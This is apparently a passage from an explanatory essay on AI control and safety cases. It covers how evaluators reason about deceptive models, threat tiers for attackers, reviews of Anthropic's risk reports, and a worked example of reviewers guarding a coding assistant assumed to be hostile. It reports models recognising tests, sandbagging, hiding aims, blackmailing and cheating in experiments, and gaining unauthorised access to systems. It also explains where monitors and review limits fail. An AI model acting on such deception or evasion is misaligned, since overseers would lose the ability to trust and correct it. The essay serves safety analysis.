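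The same people may write all the tests, in the same style and with the same blind spots, so a model that recognises one may recognise them all. S.K., a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, thinks the most advanced models probably recognise when people are testing them. If developers train a model on the results, they may also teach it to recognise tests.

Even a small chance of this makes a large difference:

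| How deceptive models behave | Chance of deception after 100 clean tests |
|---|---|
| All of them always pass | 10% |
| Half always pass, half pass each test with probability 0.95 | 5.3% |
| One in ten always passes, the rest pass each test with probability 0.95 | 1.2% |
| All of them pass each test with probability 0.95 | 0.07% |

If one in ten deceptive models can spot every test, the remaining risk is about 18 times as high as when none can. Yet a deceptive model's average chance of passing a single test rises only from 95% to 95.5%, a difference that evaluators could easily miss. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the risk would never fall below 1.1%.

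The assumption that an honest model always passes keeps the calculation simple, but it also makes a clean record as informative as possible. Real tests give false alarms. If an honest model passed each test with a probability of 0.99, the same clean record would leave a 0.18% chance of deception instead of 0.07%. One failure would raise the chance of deception from 10% to only 36%, instead of proving it.

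The calculation also limits what pessimists can claim. If good behaviour can't lower the probability of deception because every deceptive model behaves well, it can't raise that probability either. Someone who thinks the probability is 90% must have based that figure on something other than the model's good behaviour.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making claims that nobody can test in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The critics take the book's central claim to be that AI systems trained by methods like today's will have aims very unlike people's and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those aims.

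Barnett and colleagues want Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to make predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence, and call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes none. They agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as evidence would be unreasonable. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, then argued that the theory was compatible with this all along.

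Millions of people use AI every day, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares give this little weight, because developers have trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that people could use the same reasoning to explain away anyone's behaviour. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but the poisoning theory is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

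Generous colleagues and careful poisoners both hand out cookies, so by Bayes's rule the cookies don't change the probability of poison. Nobody worries, because that probability was tiny to begin with. The disagreement about AI is therefore largely about the starting probability that a model is only pretending to be friendly. The friendly behaviour of present models can't settle this if we would expect the same behaviour from both friendly models and pretenders.

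The year before the book appeared, Yudkowsky made much the same point in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024). It imagines a spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. Everyone who has withdrawn money after two years has received 144% of what they put in, and the spokesperson insists that the only scientific forecast is that this will continue. A sceptic can't say when the scheme will collapse, so the spokesperson calls the sceptic's theory unfalsifiable. But an honest fund and a fraud would both have paid the early investors. To tell which one they are dealing with, people have to consider how hard it is to earn 20% every year and how common such frauds are.

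The dialogue also distinguishes between how easily a claim can be refuted and whether it is true. If one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads, a single toss has an even chance of refuting the second claim but cannot refute the first. This is no reason to assume that every coin in the street always lands heads. Similarly, someone who sees a man running towards a cliff may not know whether he will go over it within five seconds, but that uncertainty doesn't make it more scientific to predict that he will fly.

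Herley and van Oorschot use the example of Karl Popper to show how hard it can be to judge whether a theory is testable. Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, once wrote that Darwinism was not testable, and later publicly changed his mind. Even if his first judgment had been correct, it would not have made Darwinism false.

One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue looked for people who had argued about AI as crudely as the spokesperson in 2024 and found none. Barnett and colleagues do more than extrapolate. They justify a low starting probability by arguing that training adjusts every connection in a neural network, whereas evolution could shape human brains only through the genes. Training should therefore control an AI's aims much more closely than evolution controlled people's. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of their essay replied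 that developers still steer all those connections with a fairly simple measure of success, so they have much less control than this suggests. Experiments on existing models could provide evidence about how much control developers have.

Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which existing AI systems blackmailed people in experiments, cheated at programming or made antisemitic remarks, and say these look just like what their theory predicts. But if bad behaviour is evidence for a theory, its absence has to be evidence against it. Suppose the theory is initially given a 10% chance of being true, and that some kind of misbehaviour has a 60% chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Seeing the misbehaviour raises the theory's probability to 25%, and not seeing it lowers the probability to about 5%.

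Another reply is that some risks can't be visible yet. A second commenter on the forum argued that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because there are reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems. S.K. notes that no known model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. This explains why nobody has seen an attempt, but it also means the absence of attempts can't support either side.

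### What iteration can test

Barnett and colleagues think that developers can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong. They reject Yudkowsky and Soares's sharp division between "before" and "after". They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can still correct mistakes. OpenAI made its models far more obedient to users from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by finding problems and patching them.

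Their opponents answer that iteration doesn't remove the final untested step, because some version will still be the first that could take over. How much people can learn about that version from the earlier ones depends on whether an AI's behaviour changes once it can take over.

S.K. illustrates the danger with *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which a company goes through several versions of its AI and still ends up with a hostile one. The scenario describes one way iteration could fail, but because it is fictional, it isn't evidence that iteration does fail.

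One ending of the scenario shows how hard the final step might be to test. Until the AI attacks, people see what they would see if it were safe. According to the psychologist Steven Pinker, a critic of such forecasts, the AI waits until people think they have made it safe, then brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) quotes the passage in which it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

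*AI 2027* can be partly tested because it gives dates. Its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year when they published it, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. If the predicted events don't happen in those years, that will count against the timetable, but not necessarily against the claim that an AI would hide its aims until it could win.

People in this debate have made other conflicting predictions that have already been tested. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recalls a 2022 argument about language models that couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expected larger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. Pinker's guess was easy to test, and GPT-4 showed it was wrong by doing the sum. But Alexander's correct prediction doesn't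 help to decide whether capable AI will be hostile, because people who expect it to be both capable and safe would have predicted the same thing.

### What would have shocked Yudkowsky

In March 2016 Yudkowsky said what would count against his expectations. The economist Bryan Caplan had replied on the blog EconLog to a list of Yudkowsky's claims about AI, including that there was a possibility of AI systems becoming much more capable very rapidly. Caplan replied that, taken literally, there is a possibility of this in every scenario, and wished that Yudkowsky had given a probability and a time frame. Herley makes the same complaint about warnings that something bad *can* happen without X, which mean only that X would have ruled it out.

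Yudkowsky agreed in a comment that only probabilities matter. He wouldn't name a year for the arrival of advanced AI, though he said that he seemed to be planning for something between 8 and 40 years away. Then he described an observation that would leave him "pretty shocked". It had two parts:

1. An AI passes a "no-holds-barred" Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person, covering every human ability that can be tested in an hour's conversation.
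2. Two years later, life as we know it is still continuing.

He added that he would be pretty shocked if an AI reached the first point at all before the end of the world.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego have since reported that models can pass a much easier Turing test. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each judge chatted with a person and a model at the same time and had to decide which was the person. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models instructed to adopt a human personality fooled the judges more than half the time.

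The tests reported in Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* lasted 5 and 15 minutes. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, said that the models won by being direct and making relatable mistakes, not by showing intellectual force. Yudkowsky's first condition requires a full hour and a judge who can probe any human ability. The study didn't meet that condition, so the two years haven't started.

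His additional remark can be tested without waiting two years. If expert judges questioned a current model for an hour and couldn't tell it from a person, that alone should shock him. But "no-holds-barred" is somewhat open to interpretation. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI would have to be strictly superhuman to pass as human, since it must match people at everything and also hide its differences from them. A model could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be identified by one odd habit, so AI might far exceed human ability in most fields without ever passing the test.

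Two quiet years after such a test would be evidence against a rapid path from human-level AI to disaster, but they wouldn't show that people can safely make their first attempt at controlling a much more powerful system. Yudkowsky's "pretty shocked" isn't a probability, so it also isn't clear how far he would have to change his mind.

### Assurances of safety

People can also defend the claim that AI is safe in ways that make it untestable. If a model behaves badly in an experiment, they can call the experiment artificial. If it behaves badly in public, they can call the case rare or, after a patch, say it concerned an old version. Any of these answers may be correct. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues complained that researchers build artificial settings to show that a behaviour is possible, and critics then dismiss the result as artificial. Critics could avoid this by saying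 beforehand what kind of experiment would persuade them.

Barnett and colleagues face a similar problem. They say the blackmail, cheating and antisemitism on Yudkowsky and Soares's list are all distinctly human, so the list supports a theory of human-like drives instead of alien ones. But people have done almost every kind of harm, so it is hard to think of misbehaviour that this theory would rule out. S.K. suggests GPT-4o's fascination with spirals as an example of an alien drive. The theory would be easier to test if Barnett and colleagues said what sort of behaviour they would accept as alien.

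Developers' case for iteration also needs a condition under which it would fail. Otherwise, they can count every fixed fault as evidence that iteration works and promise to fix any remaining fault in the next version. A developer could make the claim testable by predicting that its next model will take harmful actions less than half as often as the present one, on a set of tests that an outside group keeps secret until the release.

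The assurance "We found no evidence of deception" may also be weaker than it sounds, since a company that never looked could truthfully say it. Its strength depends on how likely the company's tests were to find deception if it was there, the figure that made the difference between 10% and 0.07% earlier. An outside group could estimate this likelihood by training some models to hide a harmful aim, mixing them with ordinary models and counting how many of the planted models the company's tests catch. The estimate could still be too high, because a model that became deceptive without being deliberately trained to might hide better than the planted ones.

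The claim "this AI will never cause a catastrophe" can be falsified only by a catastrophe, when the refutation would come too late to be useful and there might be no survivors. A useful assurance therefore specifies a lesser event that would make the developer withdraw it, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer during a trial. Pessimists can likewise say which results would lower their estimate of the danger, how capable the models producing those results would have to be, and how much the estimate would fall.

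## How a control proposal should state its adversary

AI companies already describe one of their adversaries quite precisely: the thief who wants to copy a model's *weights*. These are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards. In a report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted possible thieves into five categories and gave each one a staff, a length of time and a budget:

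| Category | Staff | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One capable person | Several days | $1,000 |
| Professional opportunists | One capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| Leading state agencies, ordinary operations | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million |
| The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

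Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates how feasible each one is for each category of attacker. Its five security levels match the five categories. Like a safe's rating, a level is a claim about a bounded adversary. A company at Level 4 should probably stop most ordinary operations by leading state agencies, but the level does not cover the few operations those states care about most.

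RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same categories to the know-how behind AI progress, which an employee can leak in a brief conversation. RAND calls this framework conditional because it describes the security probably needed to protect a given secret against a given adversary. It leaves open which adversaries a company should plan for.

Budgets and staff numbers become less reliable measures of an attacker's capability as AI improves. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. If AI lets one person do the work of ten, a lone professional may belong in the same category as the crime syndicates. The categories also describe people. An AI model working inside a company has no payroll and starts behind many of the barriers that a thief would have to cross, so it needs its own description.

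### Which adversaries the companies name

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends that developers argue for safety against different adversaries as their models become more capable:

| What the model can do | Adversaries the argument should cover |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams, including opportunistic thieves of the weights |
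| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-resourced groups, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Carry out sabotage while people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets | The model itself |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Users backed by top-tier states, insiders up to the chief executive, and the model itself |

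These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them alone. It also makes an exclusion for developers that are all subject to a credible safety regime, which need not treat one another as threats to their weights. The exclusion in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more important, since its security standard for the models of that time covered criminal groups and corporate spies but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

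When a proposal states which adversaries it excludes, readers can check whether the rest of its claim is consistent. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic expects that protecting weights from thieves backed by top-tier states would take security at roughly RAND's Level 4, which covers only those states' ordinary operations. That level excludes a theft that a government makes a top priority, though Anthropic also plans research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

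OpenAI and Google DeepMind also define dangerous abilities partly by who could use them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level if it could help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat, and the "Critical" level if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well to protect model weights. It also treats the model itself as a possible adversary once the model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to get past basic oversight.

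The companies are vaguer about what a model cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case about misalignment with the claim that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which roughly means that they probably could not do serious harm unnoticed. Anthropic lists as limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models get larger.

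An earlier claim of this kind had a clearer boundary. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe by acting on their own. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the assessment applied to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and to future models only within a specified scope.

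### Unable, prevented or unwilling

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's policy lists several kinds of evidence that a developer might combine when the possible adversary is the AI itself. This evidence supports claims that the model cannot cause the harm in question, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is not inclined to try.

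If the case rests on the model's inability to do the harm, the developer can assume the worst about the model's aims and leave safeguards out of the argument. But the developer must defend an upper limit on the model's ability. Failed attempts support such a limit only if the model was really trying and the testers gave it the tools and instructions that bring out its best work.

A case that relies on outside safeguards needs the most detailed description of the adversary. The developer admits that the model could do the harm if nobody interfered, but claims that reviewers, monitors or restrictions would stop it. Their success depends on what the model knows about them, how many times it can try and whether the monitor might help it. The case still needs an upper limit on the model's ability, but a higher one than a case that relies on the model being unable to do the harm.

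The claim that the model is unwilling denies that there is an adversary, rather than putting a bound on one. The developer must assume that its tests reveal the model's aims, and that those aims will stay the same in situations the tests did not include. The claim also implicitly limits the model's ability, because it assumes the model cannot fool the tests. The same test results therefore become less convincing as models become more capable.

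Combining the three claims helps most if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a catastrophe requires all three to be wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 2% chance that the model can recognise every test and every monitor. Such a model could hide its ability, conceal its aims and wait until nobody is watching, so all three claims would fail together. The chance that all three are wrong then rises to about 2.1%.

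Anthropic's August report combines all three. Anthropic claims that covert capabilities are limited, that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder misalignment. It calls prevention only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is severe. The safeguards are therefore weakest against severe misalignment, where Anthropic most depends on being right about the model's aims.

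### What METR made of the August report

In its risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report for security professionals, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims.

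They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious problem even if the conclusion is correct. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If a company's methods would produce a "low" verdict 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, that verdict reduces the chance only to about 16%.

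Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR could assess the company's reasoning better than its facts. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review.

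METR (2026) had raised related doubts in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it thought the model might have recognised the alignment tests, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but a patient hostile model would have produced the same record.

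An agreement based on limited capability lasts only while capability stays limited. METR had much more access when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Under its policy, Anthropic allows a simple case based on limited capability only while the risk is "merely plausible", and it expects a developer to need more kinds of evidence later.

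### What the statement should contain

A control proposal is easier to judge if its author says what the AI wants and what counts as the AI's success, and also fills in nine other fields.

The entry for *ability* needs a score and an account of how it was obtained. METR (2026) did this in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on a few tests METR ran itself over ten business days. The tests must also be hard enough to show the upper limit of a model's ability. The commentary on the August report notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research no longer do this because they have saturated, which means that models score too close to the maximum.

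For *knowledge of the safeguards*, the author can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and list only the few things that the AI does not know.

*Access* covers what the AI can read, change and contact, and somebody has to check it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists a different lapse, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

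*Cooperation with other systems* matters because a company may run many copies of a model and use another model to check them. The author should say which of these systems might cooperate. If the checker is a copy of the model it checks, the claim that they won't cooperate needs particularly good evidence.

The *number of attempts* depends on how soon people notice a failed attempt and what they do next. The *tolerated failure rate* is how often the safeguard may fail before its owner would call it inadequate. Without a number, readers can't tell whether Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" means that the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

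The *margin* is the difference between the AI's measured ability and the greatest ability the safeguard has been tested against. It is the distance between g and g* in Christiano's argument.

Following Herley, the author should also name an observation that would refute the claim, and somebody has to look for it. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap that it had previously missed in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content.

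Finally, the claim needs *a date or event at which it lapses*, as cryptographic key lengths do. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. That deadline is close to a lapse rule, but under a lapse rule the old claim would stop applying as soon as the stronger model started work.

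### A coding assistant, with numbers

A hypothetical card payment company uses an AI assistant to write code. The company assumes the assistant wants to put a harmful change into the live payment system, and counts a single such change as success for the assistant. Engineers and an automated checker review everything the assistant writes. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Field | Entry |
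|---|---|
| Ability | Solved 60 of 200 private security tasks, with ten tries at each and the tools it uses at work |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Knows the whole review process and the checker's code, but not which engineer will review a change |
| Access | Reads the payment code and proposes changes. Cannot approve or release them, or reach the internet. An outside tester confirms this weekly |
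| Cooperation | All ten copies work together. The engineers and the checker, which another company built, do not help them |
| Attempts | Five. Reviewers take changes in batches of five and suspend every copy if they catch a dangerous one |
| Tolerated failure rate | A 1% chance over 90 days that a harmful change goes live, supposing the assistant is hostile |
| Margin | 30 tasks. The claim covers an assistant that can solve up to 90 |
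| Refuting observation | Reviewers miss two of the 100 harmful changes that testers plant each month, or the assistant reaches the internet |
| Lapse | After 90 days, or at once if the company changes the model, its tools or the review process |

The figure of 1% comes from a trial. Security experts with AI help, who as a team could solve 90 of the 200 tasks, wrote 1,500 harmful changes and mixed them with ordinary work. The reviewers caught all of them. If they really missed 0.2% or more, they would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. With a miss rate of 0.2%, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

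1 − 0.998⁵ ≈ 1.0%

The argument depends mostly on the limit on attempts. The ten copies propose 200 changes a week, or about 2,600 in 90 days. If the reviewers only rejected each harmful change they caught and let the assistant keep working, a hostile assistant could try about 2,600 times, and its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 99.5%.

Suspension can disrupt honest work, because the rule must apply to any dangerous change, including an honest mistake. If one honest change in 1,000 triggers a suspension, the company will have to stop using its assistants about once every five weeks while somebody investigates.

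The margin has two parts. In earlier trials, the company trained copies of the assistant to do badly on purpose, and its testers still got those copies to show at least 80% of their real ability. An assistant that scores 60 could therefore have a true score as high as 75. The company adds another 15 tasks for better ways of instructing the assistant that its engineers may discover within 90 days, which brings the total to 90.

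The refuting observation requires two misses because one would be weak evidence. Reviewers who miss 0.2% of harmful changes have about an 18% chance of missing at least one of 100 such changes, but less than a 2% chance of missing two or more.

### When a stronger model arrives

If the company replaces the assistant with a model that solves 120 of the 200 tasks, the statement stops applying that day because the new model is outside the class of adversaries it covered. The safeguard may still work, but the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, which stopped one OpenAI model but not the next two, illustrates the risk of relying on the old result.

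Repeating the trial with the same 1,500 changes would test only whether the reviewers can still stop the old adversary, so the company asks its experts to write 1,500 new ones with the new model's help. Together, the experts and the model can solve 135 tasks, and six of their changes get past the reviewers. At that miss rate of 0.4%, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 2%, twice the tolerated rate.

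The company can fix this part of the problem by reviewing one change at a time, though this would slow the work. Because of luck in the trial, the true miss rate could be about 0.8%, but a single attempt would still stay within the 1% limit.

The margin is harder to restore. If the new model might also be hiding a fifth of its ability, its true score could be 150, and the allowance for better instructions raises this to 165. The company has tested its reviewers only against a team that scores 135. It would have to find stronger attackers, reduce the model's access or keep using the old assistant. A later model that solved 170 tasks would need a limit above 200, which the test can't measure because it has only 200 tasks.

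### Hidden or growing ability

The whole statement depends on its first entry, which the adversary may have falsified. A model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*. It could also become more capable after the test, as the Leela chess engine did when its developers improved the search around a year-old network. The company decides how much access the assistant gets and how large a batch is, but it cannot simply choose how capable the assistant is. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty in its policy and declines to make guarantees about a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

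A margin only partly accounts for hidden ability, because the assistant might hide its ability better than the copies the company trained to do so. The company can use a larger margin, but then it needs stronger attackers for its trials.

Lapse rules deal with steady growth. If better instructions add five tasks a month, an allowance of 15 lasts three months, which is where the 90 days come from. The rules give little protection against a sudden jump on the second day. Monthly tests would reveal a jump sooner, unless the model hid it.

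A better reply, where the work allows it, is to depend less on assumptions about the model's ability. The company could keep the assistant out of the payment code and let it work on the public website. Or it could accept a change to the payment code only with a proof, checked by a small independent program, that the change preserves the system's behaviour. The claim would then rest mostly on the permissions or the proof checker, which engineers can inspect, and much less on a test score. A capable enough model might still find a fault in either, and the proof requirement would exclude much useful code, which is meant to change what a system does.

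Some companies will find that their argument needs an upper limit on the model's ability, but that they cannot defend one. To be consistent, they should not deploy the model with that access. Anthropic used to have a similar rule. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It changed this in February 2026, arguing that less responsible developers would take the lead if it slowed down while others did not.

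Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy expert Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning the commitment, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This requirement applies only while Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

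Competition may give a company a reason to deploy a model without a defensible bound on its ability, but it is not evidence for any bound. The company can leave the entry for ability blank and explain why it is deploying the model anyway. Anthropic has made a similar promise to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add relatively little to the risk from other developers' models.
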